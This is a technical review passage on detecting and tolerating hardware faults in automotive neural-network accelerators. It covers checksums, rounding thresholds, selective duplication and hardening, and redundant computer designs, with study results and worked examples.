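Kosaian and Rashmi reduced the overhead further by choosing a different check for each layer. In many layers, the GPU spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Each thread can use that time to check its own small part of the product, which repeats some additions but requires no further memory access. In layers that keep the arithmetic units busy, one checksum for the whole product is faster. Choosing between the two cut the overhead by a factor of 1.09 to 5.3 compared with using whole-product checksums in every layer.

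Hari and colleagues also tested their checks in a neutron beam. With on-chip ECC off, the method using filter sums alone missed some errors, apparently because the inputs were already wrong. The method using both sums detected every silent error observed, with and without on-chip ECC, but so few occurred with ECC on that the result for that case is uncertain. Every input in the test was 1, so a fault that fetched the wrong activation would usually have fetched another 1 and changed nothing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the checks detect arithmetic errors, but weaker evidence that they detect errors in addressing or scheduling.

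### Sums stored before the fault

A checksum can detect damaged weights in memory only if the software sums the weights before the damage occurs. Suppose the software multiplies the weight matrix A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], but a bit flip has turned the 3 in A into a 7. The product becomes [[19, 22], [63, 74]], with column sums of 82 and 96. If the software sums the columns of A after the flip, it gets [8, 6]. Multiplying these sums by B also gives 82 and 96, so the check misses the error. If the software uses the original sums [4, 6], stored at the factory, multiplying by B gives 62 and 72, and the mismatch reveals the error.

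Factory sums are also faster, because the weights stay the same for every image. These sums are especially useful for weights that a chip copies through several buffers, some of which may have no ECC.

Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, build the checksum into the weights. They adjust the weights slightly after training so that, for example, each column adds up to zero. The layer's outputs before the activation function then also add up to zero for any input. A layer with the columns [1, 3, −4] and [2, −1, −1] and the inputs 2 and 1 produces 4, 5 and −9. If the weight 3 becomes 7, the second output rises to 13 and the total from 0 to 8. An error in the arithmetic would also change the total, so one test covers both memory and calculation.

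To repair the weights, the software searches for the smallest set of changes that makes all the sums correct again. In a test with handwritten digits, this worked with up to 210 wrong weights in a layer of about 200,000. But the search is an optimisation problem that may take too long to solve in a moving car, and correcting a calculation error requires repeating the multiplication. A more promising approach for a car is to detect errors with the zero-sum test and restore the weights from a clean copy. The method has so far been tested only on small networks.

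### Separating rounding from faults

The examples so far use whole numbers, whose sums agree exactly. Sums also agree exactly in networks with 8-bit integer weights and activations, as long as they have enough bits (Hari and colleagues used 32 bits for the checksums and 64 for the totals). Any difference then indicates a fault, so no threshold is needed.

Floating-point numbers are harder to check because their sum can depend on the order in which they are added. The 16-bit format *bfloat16* has only seven fraction bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. A checksum and a matrix product add the same numbers in a different order, so they can disagree even when the chip has no fault.

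The software therefore needs a threshold for how much disagreement is normal. The classical formula multiplies the number of products in each sum by the format's relative rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. Khosla (2026) notes in *Calibrating the Checksum* that the result is about 32 for sums of 4,096 products in bfloat16, so the formula is useless for them. Three papers from 2026 propose alternatives.

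Gao and colleagues set checksum thresholds by estimating the rounding error from the data. They use the mean, maximum and minimum of each matrix row to estimate how widely the values vary, calculate from this how much disagreement rounding is likely to cause, and scale the result by a constant measured once for each type of chip. In bfloat16, the thresholds were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, compared with 300 to 4,233 times for an earlier method. The complete checking system added about 12% to the run time of matrix products on Huawei's Ascend 910B, a data-centre chip.

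Gao and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials for each setting. The detection rate depended on which exponent bit they flipped in the result:

| Flipped exponent bit | Change in the value | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Factor of 2 | 0–20% |
| Second | Factor of 4 | 36–70% |
| Third | Factor of 16 | 73–100% |
| Fourth | Factor of 256 | Over 99% |
| Top four | Factor of 65,536 or more | 100% |

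The ranges cover four types of test data. For one type, the detection rate for the third bit fell from 73% to zero when the matrices grew to 4,096 × 4,096.

Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free matrix products on an NVIDIA T4 GPU and recorded about 80 million differences between row sums and their checksums. He fitted a statistical curve to the largest differences and extrapolated it to set a threshold at which one product in a million would cause a false alarm. At this threshold, the check caught 76% of single flips in exponent bits, below the 90% target he had set before the experiment. It caught 78% of sign flips, 5% of flips in the higher fraction bits, and none of the 600 samples with flips in the lowest three fraction bits.

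Khosla also found a programming error that could affect any such check. Extreme faults sometimes made the difference infinite or NaN, and his software failed to count some of these cases as detected. A comparison with NaN is always false, so the software has to test for such values separately.

The threshold explains many of the misses. In Khosla's test matrices, a typical entry of the product was about 21, and a single wrong entry had to be off by about 13 to trigger an alarm. By this calculation, the check would miss a single entry set to zero nearly half the time. But a zeroed 8 × 8 tile would change eight row sums, almost certainly at least one of them by more than the threshold. Checksums can therefore detect the blocks of zeros that range checks miss.

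GPUs usually add up 16-bit products in 32-bit registers and round only the final result. Gao and colleagues estimate that checking the 32-bit values can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking after rounding can. However, this normally requires changing the software that multiplies the matrices. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) avoids this by setting the standard software to output a 32-bit result and rounding it after the check. The method divides the entries randomly into groups to locate several errors at once, and recalculates each suspicious entry before changing it. It made no false corrections in their tests.

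Napolean and colleagues also show that the repair rate depends on how faults are injected. Their method located and repaired every fault injected into finished results, but only 55% of those injected into the running total during the multiplication. The latter often produced a final error of only 2% to 9% of a typical entry, and the settings were designed for larger errors. After they adjusted the settings, the method repaired 97.5% to 100% of faults in new tests. These faults were flips in two high exponent bits. When the flip could occur in any bit at random, the method repaired 42% of faults, partly because many of the errors were smaller than normal rounding errors.

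The added time would be a problem in a car. For one layer of a language model, the check took 0.62 to 0.69 milliseconds, longer than the 0.47 milliseconds for the multiplication. Running the layer twice would have been faster. Finding the errors took roughly 100 milliseconds with the quicker settings, which is the length of two frames at 20 frames per second.

### How many false alarms can a car tolerate?

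A network with 50 checked layers at 20 frames per second performs 3.6 million checks an hour. Khosla's threshold would produce about 3.6 false alarms an hour if it held for every layer. The 100,000 clean trials of Gao and colleagues rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, so there could still be up to about 108 false alarms an hour. Neither rate would be a problem if the car repeated the affected layer, but both are far too high for an alarm that stops the car.

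The repeated calculation should ideally run on a different part of the chip. As with range checks, an alarm that keeps recurring suggests a permanent fault. But a false alarm caused by rounding will also recur if the second run adds the same numbers in the same order, so that run should use higher precision where possible.

Missed errors matter more if they affect driving. Khosla cites a 2025 study of faulty servers used to train language models, in which checksums missed the silent corruption on 14 of 15 machines because the errors were too small. Small errors can build up over weeks of training, whereas a camera network starts again with each image. Flips in the fraction bits of activations also had no relevant effect on the detectors that Qutub and colleagues tested. The server result is therefore less worrying for cars, but it shows that hardware can be faulty even when its checksums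 detect no errors.

For a new driving network, 8-bit integers make checksums much simpler to use. If a team needs a floating-point format, it should check the 32-bit totals before rounding and set the thresholds using its own chip and driving images. It can then inject faults just below those thresholds to see whether they make the network miss objects.

### What codes and checksums cannot see

ECC guarantees only that a weight is read from memory as it was stored. The neutron-beam tests suggested that it misses errors in the arithmetic. Checksums cover the arithmetic but also miss some errors.

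| Fault | SECDED memory | Checksum on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | Corrects one per word and detects two | Detects it only if the weight sums are older than the fault |
| Wrong multiplication or addition | Misses it | Detects it if the error exceeds the threshold |
| Activation corrupted before the check adds up the inputs | Detects it only if it happened in protected memory | Misses it |
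| Error in an activation function, pooling or softmax | Misses it | Misses it |
| Operation skipped together with its check | Misses it | Misses it |

Running activation and pooling layers twice adds little computation. Hari and colleagues estimate that everything outside the convolutions and fully connected layers makes up less than 1.4% of the computation in two common classifiers. Transformers may be harder to protect because their fastest software calculates attention in one combined step, without storing the intermediate matrix product for a later check.

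Skipped operations need a different kind of check. If a scheduler fault skips only the matrix product, the output memory may still hold the previous frame's result, and a checksum from the new image will probably expose it. If the fault also skips the comparison, there is no alarm. Kosaian and Rashmi assume that the control logic is protected separately. A car could number each frame and require every layer to return the current number after its check, with a separate processor checking for missing or old numbers.

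### Using the vulnerability ranking

Hardware ECC usually covers a whole memory, so ranking the weights matters mainly when the protection is in software or the designer can protect only some memories. The ranking should then include bit positions. In FP32 weights, storing two extra copies of the top exponent bit would correct almost all the harmful flips and add only 6% to the memory. For 8-bit weights, the choice of layer or filter matters more.

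Because ECC removes most memory faults from the total, the team should rank the layers again before deciding where to put checksums.

Designers can prioritize checks by dividing the failure rate each check would prevent by the time it takes. Suppose a check on one layer prevents 40 FIT and takes 0.5 milliseconds, while a check on another prevents 5 FIT and takes 0.1 milliseconds. The first prevents 80 FIT per millisecond and the second 50, so the check on the first layer has priority. Designers can use the vulnerability ranking to choose which layers to protect, and then use the method of Kosaian and Rashmi to find the fastest check for each one.

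Permanent faults can justify checking a different set of layers. All layers may use the same multipliers, so a check on one layer can reveal a defect that also affects the unchecked ones. A team could choose a few layers that together use every multiplier and check them in every frame, even if some of those layers are not very vulnerable. For small, fragile layers, such as the last one in a detection head, a checksum's fixed overhead may exceed the computation needed to run the layer again, in which case duplication is better.

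## Duplicating or hardening only the vulnerable parts

Running a calculation twice and comparing the results can catch errors that codes and checksums miss, such as those in activation functions and control circuits. But doing this everywhere adds a lot of overhead. *FT-Pilot* (2026), a paper on using language models to rewrite circuit designs for fault tolerance, puts the typical hardware overhead of strong uniform protection at over 200%. Designers can instead duplicate only some parts, or build those parts from *hardened* storage cells, which a particle strike is less likely to flip. They need the combination that meets the failure target with the least added area, time or energy.

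### Why a ranking is not a design

Suppose an accelerator causes 15 FIT of critical silent errors and its share of the failure budget is 3 FIT. The protection then has to remove 80% of these errors. If block i takes up a share aᵢ of the area and causes a share sᵢ of the errors, and xᵢ is 1 for a duplicated block and 0 for any other, the problem is:

minimise Σ aᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ sᵢxᵢ ≥ 80%

The following invented example assumes that duplicating a block catches all of its errors, and it ignores the area of the comparison circuits.

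| Block | Share of area | Share of silent errors | Errors divided by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5% | 30% | 6.0 |
| Weight decoder | 8% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Data mover | 25% | 15% | 0.60 |
| Multiplier array | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Activation unit | 17% | 5% | 0.29 |

An obvious method is to protect the block that accounts for the most errors per unit of area first, then work down the list. Protecting control and the weight decoder removes 55% of the errors and adds 13% more area. Adding the data mover brings the totals to 70% of the errors and 38% more area. This still misses the target, so the method also protects the multiplier array, which brings the totals to 95% and 83%.

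Duplicating control, the decoder and the multiplier array removes exactly 80% for 58% more area. With the multipliers included, the data mover does not need to be duplicated, although it appeared to offer a larger reduction for its area than they did.

Choosing blocks in order of their share of errors would have led to this answer too, but that method fails for other targets. If the target were to remove 70% of the errors, the designer would again pick the multipliers, which adds 58% to the area, although protecting the data mover would meet the target and add only 38%. The designer therefore has to compare whole combinations of blocks, using the figures from the ranking. Five blocks have only 32 combinations, so a program can test them all.

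The choice between duplication and triplication also matters, because duplication only detects an error and the system then needs time to repeat the calculation, while triplication can correct the error immediately. *Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) compares the two for small general-purpose processors on programmable chips. Duplicating selected parts took 23% more area and detected 82% of errors. Triplicating selected parts took 58% more area and achieved a reliability gain of 0.82 on the paper's scale. Triplicating the whole processor raised the gain to 0.93 but took about 180% more area, so the increase from 0.82 to 0.93 required about twice as much added area as reaching 0.82.

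### Measuring the blocks of the Ethos-U55

Tyagi and colleagues solved a larger version of this problem for Arm's Ethos-U55, the small commercial accelerator that exceeded its ASIL D failure budget. They simulated it at register-transfer level while it ran two image classifiers and a speech recogniser. For each network, they injected more than two million faults, one per run, into *flip-flops*, the logic-circuit cells that each hold one bit. They assumed that error-correcting codes or parity protected the larger memories.

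One study of an accelerator found no link between a block's area and its sensitivity to faults. The data mover is twice the size of the weight decoder, but the two are about equally vulnerable, because the accelerator reuses most data and seldom fetches more from outside. The most vulnerable block was the *traversal unit*, which controls the order in which data passes through the multipliers.

To compare protection schemes, Tyagi and colleagues calculated the probability that a given flip-flop flips during a given clock cycle:

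P = FIT / (2²⁰ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3600 × f)

Here FIT is the failure rate per megabyte, 2²⁰ × 8 is the number of bits in a megabyte, and f is the clock frequency. The remaining terms convert a billion hours into seconds. At 50 FIT per megabyte, the paper's value for a 16-nanometre chip, and a frequency of 1 GHz, P is about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁷. The paper gives 10⁻¹⁸, which is the probability per second. Either way, two independent flips in one run are so unlikely that the accelerator's failure rate is very nearly a sum:

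SDC_NPU ≈ Σ Pᵢ × SDCᵢ

SDCᵢ is the probability that a flip at site i, meaning one flip-flop in one clock cycle, changes the network's answer. There are hundreds of billions of sites, so the researchers sampled K of the N sites in each block:

block's contribution = P × (N / K) × Σ SDCᵢ

Each type of protection changes this contribution in a simple way:

- Duplication sets it to zero, on the assumption that the comparison catches every error in the block.
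- Hardened flip-flops multiply P by the ratio of their flip rate to that of ordinary ones.
- Some hardened flip-flops also filter out current spikes from nearby logic gates. They multiply P by (FIT_hardened + α′) / (FIT + α), where α is the failure rate that spikes add without the filter and α′ is the rate they add with it.

After the sampling, evaluating another design takes only arithmetic. With four options for each of six blocks, there are 4,096 possible designs.

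The paper aims to meet ASIL D with the least area, but it formulates the optimisation problem the other way round, as minimising SDC_NPU within an area budget. Both versions produce the same curve of failure rate against area, so a designer can start from a limit on either one.

### Which protection met the ASIL D target

Tyagi and colleagues considered two hardened flip-flops. *Quatro* cuts the flip rate by 98% but still captures spikes from the logic. *TSPC-DICE* blocks the spikes but cuts the flip rate by only 75%. (The paper's table labels 0.98 and 0.75 as the share of flips that remains, but its text and results make sense only if they are reductions.)

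Using Quatro in every block added about 60% to the area and narrowly missed the target, and TSPC-DICE missed it by more. Duplication alone met the target but roughly doubled the area. The smallest designs that met the target combined all three methods. The table lists them for the 16-nanometre process, by the number of multiply-and-add units in the accelerator.

| Block | 32 or 64 units | 128 units | 256 units |
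|---|---|---|---|
| Traversal unit | Duplicated | Duplicated | Duplicated |
| Weight decoder | Duplicated | Duplicated | Duplicated |
| Multiplier array | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE | Duplicated |
| Data mover | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE | Duplicated |
| Configuration registers | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE | TSPC-DICE |
| Activation unit | Quatro | Duplicated | Duplicated |

The paper gives the area overhead as 38% in its abstract but "as low as 53%" in its results section. The results section also describes reaching the target in two steps of 15% and 30%, which add up to 45%. The 38% may come from a lighter design, mentioned in the introduction, that hardens only the data mover and the multiplier array. However, every design that the paper lists as meeting the target protects all six blocks, so 53% is the safer figure for planning.

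The extra area needed rises quickly as the failure rate nears the target. The first 15% of extra area brought the failure rate down to about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per inference. The target was between 0.1 and 0.23 × 10⁻¹⁵, depending on the size of the accelerator, and reaching it took twice as much area again. If a team could show that two-thirds of the wrong labels would never endanger anyone, the first 15% might be enough.

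Other omissions make the result look better than it is. The study leaves out crashes because they are easier to detect, but the 10 FIT budget covers them. Arm did not allow the researchers to publish the power overhead.

### Duplicating selected feature maps

Most car makers buy finished chips, so they cannot change the flip-flops. They can still use software to repeat the most vulnerable parts of the network.

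In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues ranked feature maps by the change in loss, as in HarDNN, and duplicated the filters that produce the most vulnerable ones. The layer computes both copies of each of these maps, and the software compares them and discards the duplicates before the next layer. The comparison can run in the background while the network continues.

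One study tested selective duplication on seven image classifiers with 8-bit activations, where range checks achieve little. Catching 90% of the silent errors took 62% more multiply-and-add operations on average. SqueezeNet needed only 29% more, because a small part of the network caused most of its errors. In MobileNet, 64% more computation caught nearly 98% of the errors, but catching the rest required duplicating almost everything else.

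### Repeating only uncertain images

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a method that decides for each image whether to run the classifier a second time. A classifier might give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.48 and "cyclist" 0.45. A small error could reverse their order, so the software runs the classifier on that image again and compares the answers. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, it accepts the first answer.

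The gap between the two highest probabilities was a good guide to vulnerability. When it was below 0.01, an injected fault changed the answer in 11.9% of cases on average, compared with less than 1% across all images. Catching 90% of errors required 17% more computation using the gap, compared with 31% more using only the highest probability.

Repeated runs and feature-map duplication work best together. The researchers first found which errors the repeated runs would miss, then duplicated the feature maps responsible for those errors. They chose the settings using 40,000 images and tested them on 10,000 others.

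| Method | Silent errors caught | Average extra computation | Lowest for any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated feature maps | 90% | 62% | 29% (SqueezeNet) |
| Repeated runs | 90% | 17% | 9% (ResNet50) |
| Both | 99.78% | 48% | 20% (ResNet50) |

The paper also reports a run-time overhead of 1.6% on the graphics processor of a Jetson AGX Xavier. This figure covers the duplicated feature maps in the combined design but not the repeated runs, so it is not the full overhead.

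Average overhead can also be misleading for cars, because an image that needs a second run takes twice as long. At 23 frames per second, the speed of YOLOP on a Jetson TX2, one run takes 43 milliseconds and two take 87. A car that needs a result every 50 milliseconds would then miss its deadline. Uncertain images are also likely to come many in a row, for example in fog. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar images could raise the overhead towards 100%, and suggest switching to duplicated feature maps in that case. A car maker would still need enough spare computing power for the worst case.

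The check can also miss a fault that makes the network confident in a wrong answer, like the elephant that Rech saw in a neutron-beam test. It is unclear how to apply the check to a detector, which has no single pair of leading classes. The software could process a frame again whenever a box's confidence is close to the threshold, but on a busy street almost every frame may contain such a box.

### Duplicating whole layers

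Bolchini and colleagues duplicated layers on a Jetson TX2. The processor runs a selected layer twice in a row, and a small additional layer compares the results. If they differ, the software repeats only that layer. The *robustness* of the network, meaning the probability that its output is still usable after a fault, is

R = Σ Rᵢ × tᵢ / t

where Rᵢ is the robustness of layer i, tᵢ is its run time, and t is the run time of the whole unprotected network. Duplicating a layer sets its Rᵢ to 1 and adds its run time plus that of the comparison.

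Measurements of Comma's steering network show that selective duplication helps little when layers have similar run times and similar vulnerability. The third convolutional layer causes an estimated 39% of the unusable results, and duplicating it adds 35% to the run time. The second and third layers together cause an estimated 75%, and duplicating both adds 69%. All three convolutional layers are similar in this way, so duplicating any of them increases the run time by almost the same percentage as its share of the failures.

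The savings were better for PilotNet, another steering network, and for a small image classifier. Leaving some of their layers unprotected saved about 150 milliseconds compared with duplicating every layer, and lowered robustness by only about one percentage point. In a traffic-sign classifier with very short layers, the comparisons took so long that running the whole network twice and comparing only the final outputs was faster than checking every layer.

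Bolchini and colleagues searched for the best combinations with a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful designs. The search took almost a minute, while choosing layers to duplicate in order of vulnerability took about a second. The ranking often found one of the best designs, and its other results were close. A ranking can therefore be a good starting point, though it can fail badly when a few large blocks account for most of the overhead.

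Designers can also triplicate the critical layers to correct errors without rerunning those layers. Cano-Páez and colleagues describe a variant with approximate copies, which use fewer resources but mask fewer errors.

### Averaging duplicated kernels

In *FT-DeepNets*, Baek, Chen and colleagues tested duplication on object detectors. They copied selected *kernels*, the groups of weights that make up filters, and combined each copy with the original in one of two ways. *Kernel recovery* averages the two sets of weights and runs a single convolution. *Feature-map recovery* runs both convolutions and averages their outputs, so it also reduces errors in the activations.

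The main test used a thermal-camera detector that recognizes eight types of object, including pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The researchers set 1% of its weights and 1% of its activations to zero.

| Version | Average precision | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.49 | 119 |
| Errors, no duplication | 0.26 | 119 |
| Kernel recovery, 20% duplicated | 0.35 | 103 |
| Kernel recovery, 50% duplicated | 0.36 | 100 |
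| Feature-map recovery, 50% duplicated | 0.37 | 69 |

Duplicating half of the kernels recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. For pedestrians, average precision fell from 0.26 to 0.17 and recovered to 0.21 or 0.22. Kernel recovery is the better choice here because it was almost as accurate as feature-map recovery and much faster. In a separate test on the Jetson Xavier, a similar detector took 37 milliseconds per image both without duplication and with kernel recovery, but 51 with feature-map recovery. Duplicating half the kernels in that detector's feature-extraction layers required an estimated 6.4 megabytes of extra memory for kernel recovery and 16.8 for feature-map recovery.

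Averaging is a weak way to use a second copy. If a weight of 0.8 becomes zero in one copy, the average is 0.4, so half the error remains. If a bit flip turns it into 10³⁸, the average is still enormous. Baek and colleagues tested only weights set to zero and state that their method extends to other errors, but it would need at least a range check to handle such a flip. The error rate they tested is also far higher than soft errors would cause in a car. In this type of detector, 1% of the weights in the feature-extraction layers is about 32,000 wrong values at once.

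### Combining duplication with range checks and pruning

Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, use range checks to decide between two copies. They duplicate the most vulnerable channels and add a correction step after each layer:

1. If one copy is outside the range recorded in fault-free runs, the network uses the other.
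2. If both are inside the range but differ, it uses the smaller value.
3. If both are outside, it uses zero.
4. A channel without a duplicate gets an ordinary range check that replaces outliers with zero.

The researchers flipped bits in the 32-bit weights of three image classifiers. Range checks alone kept the loss of accuracy below 4 percentage points at error rates of one flip per 10,000 to 100,000 bits, and made the networks up to 11.4% slower. Duplicating 15% of the channels added another 6.7% to 12% to the run time and reduced the remaining loss by 17% to 38%, so most of the benefit came from the range checks.

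Choosing the smaller value makes sense for these bit flips because large errors do the most harm. But when a fault sets a positive activation to zero, this rule always selects the damaged copy. For errors in stored weights, a parity bit on each copy would work better because it would show which copy contains a single flipped bit.

To make up for the lost speed, Ahmadilivani and colleagues first *pruned* the networks by removing the least vulnerable channels, then retrained them briefly. The abstract reports that pruning made the hardened networks up to 24% faster. The 24% gain was for AlexNet, an old network with very large fully connected layers, from which they removed 80% of the channels. The hardened version was 6% faster than the original unprotected network. The other two networks gained 1% and 4.7%. Many current detectors have no fully connected layers to remove, so their gains are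 likely to be closer to these lower figures.

Pruning also reduced fault-free accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points. A team would have to check whether the added errors involve rare but important objects.

### Moving vulnerable layers to another device

Some chips contain several accelerators, so a designer can also choose where each layer runs. *RAPID-DNN* divides a network between two simulated accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA. It first injects faults into each layer to identify the two or three most sensitive layers. A genetic algorithm then looks for divisions that jointly minimise run time, energy and the expected loss of accuracy from faults. To limit data transfers, each accelerator may run at most three separate groups of consecutive layers.

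When 10% of the values were corrupt, the method achieved an average accuracy of 57.3% across five classifiers, compared with 47.5% for a division that ignored faults. This 9.8-point gain is the paper's headline result, but the gain was only 0.48 to 1.26 points when 1% of the values were corrupt, and the real rate of soft errors is many orders of magnitude lower than that.

The headline overheads of 2.38% in run time and 3.34% in energy also understate the average overhead per network, because they compare totals for all five networks and one large network, VGG16, dominates those totals. Averaging the five networks' percentages gives 5.5% and 4.8%, and SqueezeNet became 14.8% slower.

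It is also unclear why moving a layer should help. Both accelerators use 16-bit numbers, and the paper does not give them different fault rates. The injection procedure it describes corrupts a layer the same way on either accelerator. In a real car, one device might have error-correcting memory or sturdier circuits, and moving sensitive layers there could protect them with little overhead. A team would need measured fault rates for each device before relying on this benefit.

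The paper's comparison of versions supports using a full search. Including reliability as a goal produced most of the gain, 7.5 points. Using each layer's measured sensitivity instead of treating all layers as equal added only 2.3 points.

### When the network or the chip changes

Selective protection depends on vulnerability measurements, which can go out of date when the neural network or the number of multipliers changes. On the Ethos-U55, the data mover was more vulnerable than the activation unit when the accelerator ran ResNet-18, but not when it ran CifarNet. With 32 multipliers, one design met the target by hardening four blocks and duplicating two, while the 256-multiplier version needed five duplicated blocks.

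Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process reduced the failure rates of the blocks by a factor of 3.3 on average. But Tyagi and colleagues warn that spikes from logic gates have become a more important source of soft errors in newer processes. Hardened cells that don't protect against these spikes could therefore become a poorer choice even as the total failure rate falls.

The most vulnerable layers differ between networks, so measurements from one network are a poor guide to another. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) reports that in a small network on a programmable chip, the convolutional layers masked most faults, while faults in the fully connected layers were more likely to change the answer. In *RAPID-DNN*, the most sensitive layers of AlexNet and ResNet18 were early convolutional layers.

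This is a particular problem for protection built into silicon, because a car maker may replace the network several times during a car's life but cannot move the duplicated circuits. In the invented example, suppose a new network increases the data mover's share of errors from 15% to 30% and reduces the multiplier array's from 25% to 10%. Duplicating control, the decoder and the multipliers then removes only 65% of the errors. Meeting the 80% target for both networks requires duplicating the data mover too, which raises the extra area from 58% to 83%.

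A chip designer can set a reliability target for each network the chip is likely to run and choose the cheapest design that meets them all. If a later network misses its target, the car maker can add software duplication to make up the difference, provided the processor has time to spare.

### When both copies are wrong

Duplication detects a fault only if the fault affects the copies differently. If a multiplier has a stuck bit and the software runs a layer on it twice, both results can contain the same error, and the comparison will miss it. Bolchini and colleagues' layer-duplication method runs both copies on the same processor and covers only soft errors. Baek and colleagues leave permanent faults to full replication or standby systems.

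A soft error can also affect both copies if they run together. When the software duplicates a filter within one convolution, the same scheduler may control both calculations. If a particle strike makes the scheduler skip them, both outputs could be zero, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Running the copies one after the other prevents this but takes longer. Neither approach detects an activation that was wrong before the layer read it.

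Duplicated circuits are better at detecting permanent faults, because a defect in one copy usually leaves the other intact. Hardened flip-flops do not help with such faults. In the smaller Ethos-U55 designs, the multiplier array and the data mover have only hardened flip-flops, so a broken multiplier could give wrong results in every frame without raising an alarm. A team using such a design needs a separate way to find permanent faults in those blocks.

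Software can reduce the risk by running the second copy on a different part of the processor, which on a graphics processor means another multiprocessor. If the copies disagree frame after frame, one of the two multiprocessors probably has a permanent fault, and a third run on another multiprocessor can show which. The method still misses defects in circuits that all multiprocessors share. Detecting those requires comparing the results with those of a separate computer.

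## Redundant computers, self-tests and checks across frames and sensors

A second computer can detect faults that two copies on one chip would share, and it may be able to drive the car if the first one fails. A designer has to provide for both functions, because detecting a fault does not steer the car, and a backup is useless if nothing detects that the main computer is wrong.

### Lockstep, two computers or three

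In *lockstep*, two processors run the same instructions and a circuit compares their outputs, typically at every clock cycle. A difference means one of them has a fault but doesn't reveal which one, so the pair normally stops. Lockstep suits small microcontrollers, but two graphics processors are much harder to keep in step because each schedules thousands of threads in its own way.

Two independent computers each have their own processor and memory, and ideally their own power supply. They compare finished results, such as lists of objects or planned paths. If one crashes, the other can carry on, but if both keep running and their results differ, further evidence is needed to determine which is right.

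Three computers can settle a disagreement by majority vote. After one fails, the remaining two can detect another error but no longer outvote it.

| Arrangement | What it detects | After the first fault | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep pair | Any difference between the processors, almost immediately | Stops, unless there is a separate backup | One processor and a comparison circuit |
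| Two independent computers | Crashes, and differences in finished results | Continues after a crash, but a silent error leaves it unclear which computer to trust | One computer |
| Three computers with voting | A wrong or missing result from any one of them | Continues with two | Two computers and a voter |
| Two computers with internal checks | Crashes, and errors that the internal checks catch | The healthy computer continues | One computer, plus the checks in both |

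How much protection a car needs depends on who is driving. NVIDIA states in its safety report that a Level 2 system, in which the driver supervises, must detect a failure and return control to the driver. At Levels 3 and 4, the system must keep operating until it reaches a *minimal-risk condition*, such as a stop at the roadside. A lockstep pair alone can meet only the Level 2 requirement.

The simplest backup only monitors a regular signal from the main computer and takes over when the signal stops. This covers crashes, which outnumbered silent errors in the neutron-beam tests of graphics processors, but not wrong results delivered on time. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 bit flips in the unprotected controller of a neural-network accelerator. The flips that had a visible effect mostly caused wrong results rather than hangs. For instance, a corrupted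 counter could make the accelerator skip operations and finish early, which would not trigger this kind of backup.

### Faults that reach both computers

Suppose two computers each fail at a rate of 1,000 FIT, and the car needs one minute to stop safely after the first failure. If the failures are independent and the car detects the first immediately, the rate at which both computers fail before the car stops is about 0.00003 FIT. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both computers, these shared failures add 10 FIT, which is the whole limit for ASIL D.

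*Common-cause failures*, which affect both redundant computers at once, can come from a shared power supply or clock, a blocked cooling system, a software bug, or a damaged wethe file that both computers load. Giving each computer its own power supply removes the first of these causes. Running one copy of the calculation slightly behind the other also helps, because a disturbance then hits the two copies at different steps. The accelerator designed by Tedeschi and colleagues uses a delay of one clock cycle.

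Neither measure helps if the design is wrong. In December 2026, Elon Musk told Tesla's shareholders that an error in the network controller of the company's HW3 driving chip had restricted its memory bandwidth, as WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) reports. He blamed an unnamed supplier's design. HW3 has about an eighth of the effective bandwidth of its successor, AI4, although Tesla had planned for about a third. Roughly four million cars have the HW3 computer.

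This design error slows the chip down but, as far as Musk's account goes, doesn't make its results wrong. It is not a random hardware fault, which is what FIT rates describe. HW3's two chips are identical, so both have the error. If a design error did corrupt results, the outputs of two such chips could be wrong in the same way and still match.

The usual answer is *diversity*, which means using different chips, software or networks. But two different networks almost never produce the same numbers, even when neither has a fault. One might give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.52 and the other 0.47, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the first would detect the pedestrian. Even the same network can give slightly different results on two types of chip, because the chips add floating-point numbers in a different order.

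Software therefore has to match the objects in the two outputs and allow for differences in position and confidence. Widening the tolerance reduces false alarms but hides more faults. Comparing planned paths can also raise false alarms, because one computer may plan to pass a stopped van while the other plans to wait behind it, and both may be right. A more useful test is for each computer to check the other's path for collisions with objects it has detected itself.

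### What production computers do

**NVIDIA.** The specification of NVIDIA's Orin platform for developers lists one main chip and a separate safety microcontroller from Infineon. According to the company's technical documentation, part of the microcontroller's role is to start the main chip's self-test, receive the results and select the response. The microcontroller can trigger a handover to the driver, but it is far too small to run the perception network, so a driverless car would also need a second large computer. NVIDIA's safety report describes redundancy and diversity in computers, sensors and software. The company's architecture allows for these, but each car maker decides how much to install.

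**Tesla.** The best account of HW3's redundancy is a talk Tesla gave at a chip conference in 2019, summarized by Cutress (2019) in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs*. The computer has two chips with separate power supplies. Four cameras run on one supply and four on the other, with overlapping fields of view, and both chips receive all the images. Each chip makes its own driving plan. If the plans agree, one chip acts and the other validates the action. Each chip uses less than 40 watts, so two fit within the computer's 100-watt limit.

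When an audience member asked what happens if the chips disagree, the speaker replied that the frame rate is high and that a dropped frame does not affect performance. Dropping a frame is a reasonable response to a soft error in one calculation. But a permanent fault would make the chips disagree repeatedly, and the car would then have to identify the faulty one.

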